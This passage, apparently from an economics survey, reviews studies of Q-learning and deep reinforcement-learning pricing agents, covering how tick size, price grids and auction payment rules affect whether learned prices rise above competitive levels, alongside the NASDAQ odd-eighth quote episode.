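Cartea and colleagues repeated the exercise for ticks from 1 down to 0.1 and ten values of μ. With Cross learning or EXP3, every run ended at an equilibrium, usually at the grid offer closest to the price without a tick. As the tick shrank, excess profits, measured by the profit version of the collusion index, fell from between 20% and 30% to around zero. The first reductions in tick size produced most of this fall, so a moderately fine grid was nearly as good for buyers as an infinitely fine one.

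On fine grids the agents seldom reached the cheapest equilibrium, so they colluded more often by Cartea and colleagues' definition. But the collusion cost buyers very little because the equilibria were so close together. How often agents miss the cheapest equilibrium is therefore a poor guide to how much buyers lose.

Finer ticks also slow learning. In one example, the agents revise their offers every millisecond with a learning rate of 0.00001. They take about 2 million rounds (33 minutes) to settle with a tick of 1, and about 200 million (8.5 trading days) with a tick of 0.1. Cartea and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the larger number of offers the agents must compare. Neighbouring offers are also harder to tell apart with a finer tick. At μ = 2, a dealer facing a rival at 1 loses about half its expected profit by offering 2, but only about 1% by offering 1.1.

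The delay makes buyers overpay for longer if the agents start with high offers and work their way down, but benefits buyers if the agents start with low ones. In practice, demand and competition would probably change within 8.5 days, so the agents might never settle.

### Plain Q-learning gets stuck

These reassuring results don't apply to ordinary Q-learning. The version Cartea and colleagues analyse has no memory of past prices, so its table has a single row with one entry per offer.

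Suppose the rival always offers 1, and the agent's table shows 0.20 for an offer of 2 and 0.10 for an offer of 1. Suppose also that the agent cares only about immediate profit and never experiments. It offers 2, earns 0.24 on average, and raises that entry towards 0.24. The entry for 1 stays at 0.10 because the agent never makes that offer, even though it would earn 0.50 by doing so. The rival earns 0.88, but would earn more if it also offered 2.

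This is the earlier case of a learner stuck at a high price. The learner isn't playing a best response, so the pair of offers is not a Nash equilibrium and the bounds L* and U* don't constrain it. In the calculations of Cartea and colleagues, Q-learning agents usually ended with unequal offers, often above the highest-priced equilibrium. Finer ticks reduced their excess profits only from 30–40% to 20–30%.

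The two modified versions of Q-learning avoid the trap by correcting neglected entries. Frequency-adjusted Q-learning takes a larger step when it updates the value of an offer it rarely makes. Synchronous Q-learning updates every entry each round, using the profit that each offer would have earned. This requires more information, but a dealer who can see the other orders on an exchange can often work out those profits.

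Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, also find that Q-learning market makers charge more than the competitive price, and that their markup is larger when feedback about each price is noisier. This effect of noise is consistent with a failure to learn. If the market makers were deliberately keeping prices high, noise should make that harder, because they would have more trouble noticing a rival's price cut.

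### Learners that approach the competitive price

*Equilibria and Learning in Competitive Market Making* (Onger and Foscari, 2026) partly explains why some methods benefit from a finer tick and others don't, though it studies a different market. In that market, dealers quote both a buying and a selling price. A trader who knows the true value of the asset always trades, buying if the value is above the midprice and selling if it is below. The best quote wins the whole order, and dealers who tie share it.

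Dealers need a spread to avoid losing money because the trader knows more than they do. In equilibrium, they sell at the asset's average value when that value is above the midprice and buy at its average value when it is below. If the value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the midprice is 0.50, and dealers buy at 0.25 and sell at 0.75. They make no profit on average. This is a stricter standard than in Cartea and colleagues' market, where dealers earn a profit even without a tick.

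The result covers learners with no internal regret. Over a long run, such an agent could not have earned noticeably more per round by replacing one of its quotes with another every time it used that quote. The stuck Q-learner doesn't meet this condition, since replacing every 2 with a 1 would have doubled its profit. Two agents that both offer 2 in Cartea and colleagues' market do, because each earns 1 and would have earned only 0.88 by offering 1. So having no internal regret doesn't rule out a higher-priced equilibrium on a coarse grid.

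Onger and Foscari prove that as the tick shrinks towards zero, so does the average distance between these learners' market prices and the range of competitive prices. This happens because undercutting a rival's selling price by one tick is profitable once that price is more than a certain number of ticks above the break-even level, and that number stays fixed as the ticks get smaller.

The proof requires the asset's value to have a continuous density that is positive throughout its range. The distribution must also be such that when the midprice rises by one cent, the two break-even quotes together rise by no more than two cents. The example with values between 0 and 1 meets this condition easily, since each quote rises by half a cent. The theorem concerns prices averaged over a long time. If the market has several competitive equilibria, the learners' average prices end up near the range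 those equilibria span, but the theorem doesn't establish that the learners settle on one equilibrium or how long they take to get near the range.

In the simulations, two dealers learned for 100,000 rounds at each tick size, with 100 runs per size. Their quotes moved closer to the competitive ones as the tick shrank, though not at every step. In a second set of simulations, the tick stayed at 0.1 and the asset became more volatile. The learned spread grew almost in proportion to the volatility, as the theory predicts, but was consistently wider than the competitive spread. The grid may explain part of the difference, because at a standard deviation of 0.1 the competitive quotes are about 0.42 and 0.58, and neither is a multiple of 0.1.

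### The missing odd eighths

Human dealers appear to have faced the same choice of equilibrium. In the early 1990s, NASDAQ dealers quoted most stocks in steps of an eighth of a dollar (12.5 cents). Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found that 70 of 100 actively traded NASDAQ stocks, including Apple, had almost no quotes ending in an odd number of eighths. Dealers in these stocks would quote $20¼ or $20½ but hardly ever $20⅛ or $20⅜. If every quote is a multiple of 25 cents, the spread is at least 25 cents, or two ticks, even though the rules allow one.

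Newspapers reported the finding on May 26 and 27, 1994. Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994) report in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* that dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began using odd eighths heavily on May 27, and that average spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. Dealers in Apple did the same on the next trading day. Individual quotes for Apple and Microsoft show that almost all the dealers switched together.

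The tick did not change, and it's hard to name a cost that would have halved overnight. The drop is consistent with a sudden move from one equilibrium to another. Such switches also happened in both directions. Christie and Schultz (1999), in *The initiation and withdrawal of odd-eighth quotes among Nasdaq stocks*, studied 67 stocks whose dealers began quoting in odd eighths and 58 whose dealers stopped, and the change often took no more than a day.

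In the model of Kandel and Marx (1997), *Nasdaq market structure and spread patterns*, a minimum price step keeps competition from driving spreads down to cost, and dealers can coordinate by avoiding odd ticks. Even eighths would then be the obvious prices to settle on. The tick size also seems to have affected spreads directly. NASDAQ stocks priced below $10 could trade with a smaller tick, and *Tick size, spreads and liquidity* (2000) finds that this narrowed spreads by two to four cents a share, with the largest reductions in stocks whose dealers avoided odd eighths.

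Godek, in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, attributes the pattern to preference trading rather than coordination among dealers. In preference trading, brokers send orders to a chosen dealer who matches the best price, so a dealer who improves a quote gains little business. In the model of Cartea and colleagues, this would be a market with a low μ, where the wide spread may be the only equilibrium. Preference trading could explain why many stocks had wide spreads but not, on its own, why some of those spreads narrowed in a day.

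The wider effect is also in dispute. Barclay (1997), in *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq*, studied stocks that had moved to other exchanges and found that spreads fell more in those whose NASDAQ dealers had avoided odd eighths. Benston (2007), in *Did NASDAQ market makers successfully collude to increase spreads?*, repeated the comparison with 1,044 stocks and objected that many of the comparison stocks already had spreads of about one tick, which could hardly fall. When Benston excluded those stocks and 21 thinly traded ones with spreads of $1.50 or more, the difference reversed. Benston also cites four studies that did not find the drop of May 1994 in the other stocks whose dealers avoided odd eighths. Barclay was a consultant to investors suing the dealers, and the dealers' association had hired Benston in 1995 to review the original studies. The evidence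 for a sudden switch is strong for a few heavily traded stocks and much weaker for the market as a whole.

### Should we call it collusion?

Cartea and colleagues call it tacit collusion whenever agents settle on an equilibrium more profitable than the cheapest one, and they see a gradual form of reward and punishment in the learning process. If one agent starts offering 1 more often, the other slowly learns to do the same, and the first loses its earlier high profits. They concede that one could also say the agents blunder into the more expensive equilibrium.

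Punishment does very little to sustain the higher price in this account. A dealer who cuts from 2 to 1 sees its expected profit fall from 1 to 0.88 before the rival reacts, so it would stay at 2 even if it knew the rival would never respond. By the stricter standard of Calvano and colleagues, choosing a higher-priced equilibrium is therefore not collusion, and "coordination" is a better word for it. The buyer pays the same either way, but the distinction matters for the remedy, because a smaller tick reduces the gain from coordination but may not affect a price sustained by threats.

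The usual measures can't settle the question either, because they use the one-shot Nash price as a benchmark and here there are two. With a tick of 1 and μ = 2, agents who offer 2 score 1 on the price version of the collusion index if the benchmark is the equilibrium at 1. If the benchmark is the equilibrium at 2, it equals the monopoly price and the index is undefined. Observing that dealers change their spreads together doesn't help much, since Onger and Foscari show that competing dealers all widen their spreads when an asset becomes more volatile.

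The NASDAQ dealers look more like colluders than the learning agents do. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Charges 24 Major Nasdaq Securities Firms with Fixing Transaction Costs* (1996), traders telephoned colleagues at other firms who had quoted an odd eighth, told them to correct it, and sometimes refused to deal with those who wouldn't. One complaint was "You're spoiling it for everybody." The same dealers traded with each other in eighths on Instinet, a separate system. They would not have needed to make those calls if undercutting had been unprofitable anyway.

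Even so, the SEC endorsed the Justice Department's conclusion in a 1996 report that there was no evidence of an express agreement among all the dealers, and added that the convention harmed investors regardless. The 24 firms settled without admitting anything. Their settlement with the Justice Department, *United States v. Alex. Brown & Sons, Inc., et al* (1996), banned both the convention and the harassment, but also stated that parallel conduct alone would not prove a violation.

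An experimenter can test software agents for punishment by forcing one to undercut for a single round. If the agent loses money in that round, the price was an equilibrium without threats. If it gains at first and then loses more in a price war, punishment may be holding the price up. Cartea and colleagues ran this test on Q-learning agents that could remember the previous round's offers, with ticks of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Almost all the high offers these agents settled on were above the highest-priced one-shot equilibrium. A forced cut started a price war, after which the agents gradually returned to their earlier offers.

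## Learned high prices and the coarseness of the price grid

Cartea and colleagues forced an undercut, which started price wars among agents with a memory. Calvano and colleagues had run a similar test in an earlier, better-known experiment. Their Q-learning agents settled on prices well above the Nash price, fought a short price war when one undercut, and then returned to high prices. Much of the worry that simple pricing software can learn to collude comes from this result. But the agents had only 15 prices to choose from, and researchers have since disputed both what the price wars mean and how much the high prices depend on having so few options.

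### The 15-price experiment

The market is the one described earlier, with two firms, a Nash price of 1.473 and a monopoly price of 1.925. To build the grid, Calvano and colleagues took the range between those two prices, extended it by a tenth of its length at each end and spaced 15 prices evenly along it. The grid runs from about 1.43 to 1.97 in steps of about 0.039 and includes neither the Nash price nor the monopoly price.

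Each agent sees only the two prices from the previous period. Its table starts with the average profits it would earn against a rival that picks prices at random. In the main example, random exploration alone updates each of the 3,375 entries about 20 times before the exploration fades out.

The agents averaged 0.85 on the profit version of the collusion index. When Calvano and colleagues varied the learning rate and the speed at which exploration fades, across 10,000 combinations, the average stayed between 0.70 and 0.90. Both firms charged the same constant price in only 28% of sessions. In another 37% they charged constant but different prices, and in the rest prices cycled.

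Because high prices might just mean that the agents had failed to learn, Calvano and colleagues looked for signs of strategy. In one check, they removed the agents' memory of past prices, so the agents couldn't respond to a rival's undercutting. These agents earned only slightly more than rounding prices to the grid would explain.

The other check forced one of the settled agents to cut its price for a single period to whatever earned the most against its rival's current price. The rival then cut its own price, and over the next few periods both prices climbed back. Calvano and colleagues read this as the reward and punishment that their definition of collusion requires.

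Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test on their 1,024 pairs of agents and got the same result. The rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs, on average from 1.775 to almost exactly the Nash price. Prices returned to their old pattern in 98% of pairs, usually within about five periods. The undercutting agent gained 0.035 in the period of the cut and lost 0.208 afterwards, after discounting. Undercutting for one period was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

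### Tests on frozen agents

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then tested whether the price war was a punishment. They disturbed the pairs in other ways, with learning switched off so that each agent followed its finished table.

In one test, an agent was forced to raise its price to the monopoly level. Although this helps the rival by bringing it customers, the rival cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, much as it did after an undercut. Epivent and Lambin had already found this in the same market. They also found that when the whole grid is below the Nash price, agents start price wars in response to increases towards Nash, even though there are no high prices to protect.

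These responses don't rule out a punishment scheme, which may react to any departure from the agreed price. But there is a simpler explanation for the return to high prices. With frozen tables, each period's two prices determine the next two, and only 225 pairs of prices are possible, so the agents must eventually settle on fixed prices or a repeating cycle. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of agents, every starting point led to the same final price or cycle, so these agents go back to their old prices after any disturbance. Even agents whose tables were filled with random numbers returned in 70% of trials, though they took about 14 periods, compared with about 5 for the trained pairs.

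An agent that had learned a collusive strategy of its own should be able to use it with a new partner. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso formed 2,000 new pairs from agents trained in separate runs. The price version of the index fell from 0.67 to 0.13, equivalent to an average price of about 1.53. It fell just as far when the two agents came from pairs that had settled on the same price.

Calvano and colleagues paired trained agents with new partners and let them keep learning. Their profit index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) used a 20-price grid, froze the agents before swapping them, and found that prices were at the Nash level on average. The paper attributed this to overfitting, in that each agent's table suits only the partner it trained with. When each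 agent could see only its own last price, high prices carried over to new partners.

The last test measures how much an agent could gain from the best possible deviation. A frozen partner always responds to the same pair of prices in the same way, so one can calculate exactly which price earns the most after each of the 225 possible pairs, counting later profits. Following that plan raised an agent's profit by 17.5% on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already doing the best they could against their partner, and both agents were doing so in only one pair.

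The forced cut misses these gains because it lasts one period, after which the agent goes back to its old table. An agent that planned for the rival's reaction could do better. For example, if the rival's table happens to prescribe a high price after one particular pair of low prices, the agent could steer towards that pair and then undercut again. Other learning programs may be able to find such openings. In *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, agents with neural networks quickly did better than the previously trained Q-learning agents they played against.

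This is hard to reconcile with Calvano and colleagues' report that about half of their sessions were Nash equilibria, and that the average agent lost only 0.2% of profit by not playing its best response. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the older measure considered only cases where an agent changed one price and then returned to its usual behaviour. They also trained their agents differently, stopping after exactly 2 million periods, with a restart every 10,000. When they trained five pairs until behaviour was stable, as Calvano and colleagues had, the average gain from the best deviation fell to 10.4%. More training seems to reduce the gain without eliminating it, though five pairs is a small sample.

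The retaliation makes a simple undercut unprofitable, but it would not stop a rival that plans ahead. It may still matter during training, because an exploring Q-learner typically tries one random price and then goes back to following its table, and this kind of deviation loses money.

### Finer grids and thinner training

Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, studied Q-learning agents that take turns setting prices. With few prices to choose from, the agents learned to hold a high price as an equilibrium of the repeated game. As Klein added prices, they more often ended up in asymmetric price cycles, with average prices still above the competitive level. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, notes that finer price grids lowered profits both in Klein's experiments and in those of Calvano and colleagues. It suggests that a better learning method might not have this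 problem, since Q-learning treats every price as unrelated to its neighbours. For example, what an agent learns about charging 1.60 doesn't change its estimate for 1.61.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso measured the effect in the market of Calvano and colleagues. They divided the same price range into finer and finer grids and trained 1,024 pairs of agents on each for 2 million periods. The last column gives the price version of the index. The two columns before it follow from the set-up, since an agent with m prices has m × m situations with m actions in each, and updates one entry per period.

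| Prices on the grid | Entries in the table | Average updates per entry | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3,375 | 590 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 125,000 | 16 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 2 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 8,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

The experiment changed two things at once, so it doesn't establish that a fine grid makes markets competitive. The grid became 14 times finer, and the average number of updates per table entry fell by a factor of about 2,400. With 200 prices, the table has 8 million entries. The 2 million updates could reach at most a quarter of them, so at least three quarters still held their starting values at the end.

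Lopes de Moraes and De Losso had predicted the fall because a larger table would spread the same amount of exploration over more situations, and they don't claim to have isolated the effect of the grid. They would need about 4.7 billion periods to train each table entry as much with 200 prices as with 15.

The index may also level off near 0.23 because of the starting values in the agents' tables. The paper doesn't state these values, but they may be the same kind that Calvano and colleagues used, which were the profits an agent would earn against a rival that prices at random. The best reply to such a rival is a price of about 1.58, which gives an index of 0.24, so agents that had learned almost nothing would all charge about that much. This would also explain why the pairs became so alike, with the standard deviation of the index falling from 0.13 on the coarsest grid to less than 0.003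 on the two finest. If this guess is right, the results for the finest grids mostly reflect the starting values, and well-trained agents might price quite differently.

In their market for a risky asset, Colliard and colleagues separated the effect of a finer price grid from the effect of having fewer tries at each price. Their agents have no memory, so each agent's table is a single list of prices, which ranges from 13 prices at a tick size of 1 to 1,399 at a tick size of 0.01. They first kept the total amount of exploration the same for all five tick sizes, which gave each price nearly 1,000 random tries on the coarsest grid and about 9 on the finest. The agents' spreads rose as the tick shrank from 1 to 0.1, then fell slightly at smaller ticks. When they increased exploration on the finer grids so that each price got about 90 random tries at every tick size, spreads fell as the tick shrank.

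In that market, a finer grid by itself makes prices more competitive, because an agent gives up less when it undercuts by one tick. Too little training has the opposite effect and can hide the benefit. A trading firm that keeps the same software settings after an exchange cuts the tick size could end up with wider spreads than before.

Too little training seems to raise prices in Colliard and colleagues' market but lower them in Calvano and colleagues' market, probably because of where the agents start. Colliard and colleagues' agents start with high prices and learn to undercut each other step by step, so those that stop learning early are still charging too much. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, points out that Calvano and colleagues' agents first cut their prices towards the Nash level and only later raise them. If training ends before they start raising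 prices, prices stay low.

### Why the agents don't undercut

*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites the argument that the prices themselves, not the strategies behind them, harm customers. The remedy still depends on why no agent cuts its price, and researchers have proposed four main reasons.

Besides the forced price cut, the best evidence that the agents learned punishment is that they priced almost competitively when they had no memory or cared little about the future, two conditions under which punishment can't work.

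However, the memory comparison has the same weakness as the grid comparison. An agent without a memory has a table of 15 entries instead of 3,375, so if the exploration schedule stayed the same, each entry got hundreds of times as many random tries. These agents may have priced lower because they couldn't punish, or because they had learned their smaller table properly.

**Too little exploration.** A learner can get stuck at a high price because it hasn't learned that a lower one earns more. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove that this can happen to all the firms at once. Suppose the two kettle shops start with every table entry at zero and by chance both charge $15 in every period of exploration. Each earns $250 a period, so the entry for $15 becomes positive while the others stay at zero. When exploration ends, both shops keep charging $15, although either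 could earn $400 by charging $14.

The proof holds for any finite grid, so the trap can occur even on a fine one. A finer grid may make this route to it less likely, since the chance that both firms pick a given price on their first random draw is 1 in 225 with 15 prices and 1 in 40,000 with 200. By the same reasoning, chance can also lock in a competitive price.

Bichler and colleagues cite a study in which Q-learning agents that explored enough did not collude. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe a related result by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes. Short-sighted agents reached the competitive price once they used synchronous updating, which corrects the estimated value of every price each period. Both results suggest that the agents were missing information. However, profits in Calvano and colleagues' experiments tended to be highest when agents explored extensively, up to a point. This suggests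 that too little exploration is not the only cause of high prices.

**Correlated errors between learners.** Learners can make the same error together, which Banchio and Mantegazza call spontaneous coupling. It needs neither memory nor punishment. Suppose the kettle shops tend to change their prices at the same time. When both charge $15, each earns $250, and when both charge $14, each earns $200, so each shop's table gives $15 the higher value. A shop would earn $400 by charging $14 alone, but this barely affects its table because the shops rarely charge different prices. Both tables are wrong in the same way, and each shop's behaviour sustains the other's error.

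According to Chica and colleagues' summary, agents in this model keep cycling through high prices when they rarely explore. The model has no memory, so it can't fully explain agents that respond to last period's prices. But it fits the re-matching results, since agents from separate runs have no shared history to keep their errors aligned.

The clearest case of noisy feedback leading to high prices comes from Colliard and colleagues, whose agents can't see past prices and so can't punish each other. The asset is worth 0 or 4 with equal probability, and the customer's valuation varies widely. The competitive price is 2.68, and the highest one-shot equilibrium price on the grid is 2.80. After a million customers, the agents charged 4.97 on average, and none of the 1,000 runs ended at a competitive price.

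At a price of 5.00, each agent earns 0.30 per customer on average, and an agent that undercuts to 4.90 earns 0.59. But the undercutting agent only observes its profit from one customer at a time, which is zero if the customer doesn't buy and either 0.90 or 4.90 if the customer does, depending on the asset's value. These profits have a standard deviation of 1.71, so the average of 90 tries would typically be off by 0.18, more than half of the 0.29 gain the agent has to detect.

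The rival also adds noise by changing its prices while it learns. When Colliard and colleagues held one agent's price at 5.00, the other learned to undercut it, but the typical run needed tens of thousands of customers. In the main experiment, agents undercut each other while prices were high and the gain from undercutting was large, and stopped once the gain was too small to detect with their remaining exploration.

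This can't explain much of what Calvano and colleagues found, because demand in their market isn't random, and an agent's profit at a given price varies only when its rival's price does. The four causes can also operate together, in mixtures that may differ between markets. For the original 15-price agents, the tests on frozen pairs favour a mixture of retaliation against simple price cuts and ignorance of better cuts. The tests don't show how much each contributed while prices were rising.

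### Agents without a price grid

Neural networks can output any price in a range, so using them is a more direct test of whether agents need a price grid to learn high prices. *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2024) compared several methods, with 50 runs of each. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a network to give the probability of each price and limits how much one update can change those probabilities. The study tested PPO with both a continuous price range and a grid of 15 prices. Soft actor-critic (SAC) trains one network to choose prices and another to estimate their value, and rewards the agent for keeping some randomness. Deep Q-learning replaces the table of ordinary Q-learning with a network but still needs a grid.

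The table shows how often the two firms ended up at competitive prices, first with identical products and then with the demand formula of Calvano and colleagues.

| Method | Prices | Identical products | Differentiated products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 15 | 0% | 0% |
| Deep Q-learning | 15 | 0% | 38% |
| PPO | 15 | 0% | 40% |
| PPO | continuous | 46% | 76% |
| SAC | continuous | 0% | 12% |

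In a third market, where each firm could make only a limited amount, no method ever reached competitive prices.

Part of the gap between the two PPO rows comes from the scoring, so they are weaker evidence against coarse grids than they seem, even though the method is the same and only the prices differ. Deng and colleagues count a run as competitive if its price index is below 0.05. With identical products, agents can meet that threshold on this grid only by earning nothing. Cost is zero and the grid runs from 0 to 1, so the lowest price that earns a profit is about 0.07. If both firms charge 0.07, they are in a one-shot Nash equilibrium, because neither gains by changing its price. But the monopoly price is 0.5, so their price index is 0.14 and they count as colluding.

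The same thing happens with differentiated products, to a lesser extent. The 15-price grid has two one-shot equilibria in which both firms charge the same price, at 1.466 and 1.505. The second scores 0.07, which is above the margin of 0.05, so it too counts as collusion. The margin was partly meant to allow for a Nash price that isn't on the grid, but these grids are too coarse for a margin that small. Without the distribution of final prices in each run, we can't tell how much of the difference between 40% and 76% would remain under a fairer threshold.

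The choice of settings may have helped PPO as well. Deng and colleagues tuned the neural-network methods by fixing one firm at the Nash price and picking the settings with which the other firm reached that price fastest. This favours agents that are good at finding competitive prices. Frick briefly reports the opposite result for PPO in the same differentiated market, so the outcome evidently depends on more than the choice of method. In Frick's test, PPO scored more than 0.80 on the profit index within about 5,000 periods by charging high prices regardless of what the rival did.

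Frick's main experiment uses a version of SAC that maximises average profit without discounting the future. Over 100 runs with continuous prices, the profit index ended between 0.10 and 0.60, with a mean of about 0.30. If both firms charged the same price, an index of 0.30 would mean a price of about 1.56, which is above the Nash price but far below the Q-learning agents' 1.775. Firms that priced at random would have an index of about 0.40, so the index alone doesn't show cooperation.

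To look for punishment, Frick forced single-period price cuts after 50,000 periods of training. The cut was unprofitable in 36% of tests, but this does not by itself show punishment, because a cut is also unprofitable at the Nash price. After only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to Nash, the share was 41%. The price response after the cut is more informative. In the runs where the cut was unprofitable, the rival cut its price for one period, and then both gradually raised their prices back up, matching each other.

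In one run that Frick examined closely, prices returned to the high level after a small cut but settled near the Nash price after a large one. Most of the frozen Q-learning pairs returned to the same prices after any disturbance, so Frick's agents seem to have learned a more conditional response. Even when a cut was profitable, the gain was typically a few hundredths of a percent. In 83% of the cases where a single cut was unprofitable, repeating it for five periods was unprofitable too. Frick didn't calculate the best possible deviation or test the agents with new partners, and those tests gave the strongest evidence against the claim that Q-learning agents sustain high prices through punishment.

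Whether any of this could happen in a real market depends on how fast the agents learn. If prices change once an hour, 2 million periods last 228 years. *Artificial Collusion* concludes that Q-learning can reach collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to the firm's goals. Frick's 50,000 periods would take only about six years, but costs and demand would have to stay the same throughout.

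### What a coarse grid adds

Agents can learn to charge high prices without a coarse grid. Colliard and colleagues' agents had 139 prices to choose from in the main experiment and still charged far more than the competitive price. SAC agents, which have no grid, usually stay above the Nash price. But the very high prices in the original experiment do seem to depend on a small table. In the studies described here, no Q-learning result on a fine grid comes close to an index of 0.67, although none of the fine-grid agents in the original experiment's market had comparable training.

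A coarse grid seems to raise prices here mainly by giving the agents few enough situations that they can settle into a stable routine before exploration ends. In Cartea and colleagues' market, the grid raised prices mainly by creating extra one-shot equilibria, but such equilibria explain little of the increase here. The higher of the two on the 15-price grid scores only 0.07, so the rest of the 0.67 must come from how the agents learned and how they respond to each other.

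The price grid is also part of the agents' design rather than a market rule, so learning high prices on it isn't boundary exploitation, however high they go. A regulator couldn't solve the problem by allowing finer prices, because a shop that can already charge any whole number of cents can still give its pricing software a list of only 15 prices.

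## Bid increments and payment rules in auctions

When Calvano and colleagues removed their agents' memory of past prices, prices fell almost to the competitive level. In first-price auctions, however, bidders without memory have paid much less than the competitive price. In one set of experiments they paid about a quarter of it, while identical bidders in a second-price auction paid the full competitive price. The bid increment, the payment rule and the learning method all affect this result, and later studies disagree about how far it extends to other learning methods.

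### Winning by one increment

*Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) models two bidders who each value an item at 1 and can bid any multiple of 0.05 from 0.05 to 0.95. If both bid 0.20, a coin toss decides the winner and each earns 0.40 on average. The table shows what one bidder earns by changing its bid while its rival stays at 0.20.

| Bid | First-price auction | Second-price auction |
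|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

In the first-price auction, the best bid is 0.25, exactly one increment above the rival's 0.20, because each further increment adds 0.05 to the price and wins nothing extra. With an increment of 0.10, the best bid would be 0.30, so the best bid depends on the increment, much as undercutting a rival by one tick depends on the tick size. In the second-price auction, the winner pays the rival's 0.20 whatever its own bid, so it gains nothing by bidding 0.25 rather than 0.95.

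If the bidders always knew each other's bids, they would keep outbidding each other by one increment until they got close to 1. The first-price auction is the kettle market in reverse, since a bid two increments below the value corresponds to a price two ticks above cost. Two bidders are therefore in a one-shot equilibrium if both bid 0.95 or if both bid 0.90. At 0.90 each earns 0.05 on average, and a bidder who raised its bid to 0.95 would also earn 0.05. Banchio and Skrzypacz overlook the equilibrium at 0.90, which Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2024) point out in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*. The second-price auction on this grid has only the equilibrium at 0.95, so in equilibrium a seller who switches from second-price to first-price loses at most 0.05.

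### Bids that settle low

Banchio and Skrzypacz had pairs of Q-learning agents bid against each other in up to a million auctions, and repeated this 1,000 times for each payment rule. The agents don't see past bids, so each has only 19 table entries, one for each possible bid. The discount factor is 0.99 and the learning rate is 0.05. Every entry starts higher than any profit the agent could make, which is called optimistic initialisation. Each bid the agent tries then does worse than its entry, so the agent goes on to try the others. It also bids at random 2.5% of the time at first, and about 0.3% of the time after 10,000 auctions.

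In the second-price auction, the agents always ended up bidding 0.95. In the first-price auction, the average final bid was 0.24, but bids varied widely between runs. The two agents in a run nearly always finished on the same bid, so each would earn 0.38 per auction at a bid of 0.24, compared with 0.025 at a bid of 0.95.

These low bids are not an equilibrium, because either agent could gain by bidding one increment more. Stopping exploration too early does not seem to explain them, because they also appeared when agents never stopped exploring. Banchio and Skrzypacz ran 100 million auctions in which agents kept bidding at random 0.1% of the time. The bids never settled, and most of the time they moved between pairs of low values.

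To see how bids can come back down, suppose both agents bid 0.30 for a long time. Each earns 0.35 per auction on average, so its entry for 0.30 approaches 0.35/0.01 = 35. Then one agent tries 0.35, wins every time and earns 0.65 per auction, so it switches to 0.35. The other agent loses every auction, and its entry for 0.30 slowly falls until the agent tries another bid. If it also tries 0.35, the two share the wins again, but each earns only 0.325 per auction on average, and the entries for 0.35 drift down towards 32.5.

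The agent that moved first still has an entry of about 35 for 0.30. It updates an entry only when it makes that bid, so this one dates from when both agents were bidding 0.30. The entry is now higher than the one for 0.35, so the agent returns to 0.30. The other agent may by chance do the same, which puts both back at 0.30. This resembles the spontaneous coupling described earlier.

The one-increment incentive keeps the agents near their old bids while this happens. An agent that tries 0.60 against 0.30 wins, but soon finds that 0.35 also wins and costs less. In a second-price auction it would pay 0.30 either way, so it has no reason to lower its bid. The loser can then win only by bidding above 0.60, and bids keep rising until they reach 0.95.

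Banchio and Skrzypacz tested three other explanations for the gap between first-price and second-price bids and found little support for any of them. The first was that second-price auctions are easier to learn because the highest possible bid is at least as good as any other, whatever the rival does. No bid has that property when the winner pays a weighted average of the two bids, yet agents' bids still reached 0.95 when the payment rule was close to second-price. The second was that agents in first-price auctions have trouble finding profitable bids because fewer exist. Limiting agents' experiments to neighbouring bids largely removes that difference, but it barely changed the results. The third was the starting point. When both agents started at 0.40 and explored more, second-price bids climbed back up and first-price bids stayed low.

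They then pushed bids down artificially by sometimes making the agents choose the lowest bid whose estimated value was close to the highest. With this push, second-price bids also tended to settle below 0.95. This supports the one-increment explanation only indirectly, because it shows that a downward push can produce low bids but doesn't measure how strong the natural push is in a first-price auction.

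The result also depends on whether agents can choose bids that nobody would want to make. An agent that bids 0.05 rarely wins against a rival bidding at random, so its estimate of that bid's value is low early on, even though sharing the item at that price would earn both agents the most. Banchio and Skrzypacz added seven bids from −0.30 to 0, which amount to staying out of the auction. Against random bids from this longer list, 0.05 wins almost 30% of the time. The agents never settled on any of the new bids, but they ended up at the lowest positive bids more often.

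### Telling losers what they needed to bid

In 2019, Google switched its Ad Manager auctions for display advertising from second-price to first-price. It also began telling bidders the minimum bid that would have won. A bidder can use this information for the synchronous updating described earlier, correcting its whole table after each auction.

Suppose both agents have just moved from 0.30 to 0.35. Each now learns that 0.30 would have lost, so its outdated entry for 0.30 falls quickly and it has no reason to go back. Each also learns that 0.40 would have earned 0.60 instead of 0.325, so it bids higher. In 500 first-price runs with this kind of updating, Banchio and Skrzypacz found that bids rose to around 0.90, one of the two equilibria.

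The seller benefits only if the bidders' software uses the information in this way. Software with a memory could use it differently, for example to check that a rival is still taking turns to win. Banchio and Skrzypacz acknowledge that revealing more could then backfire.

### Other learners in the same auction

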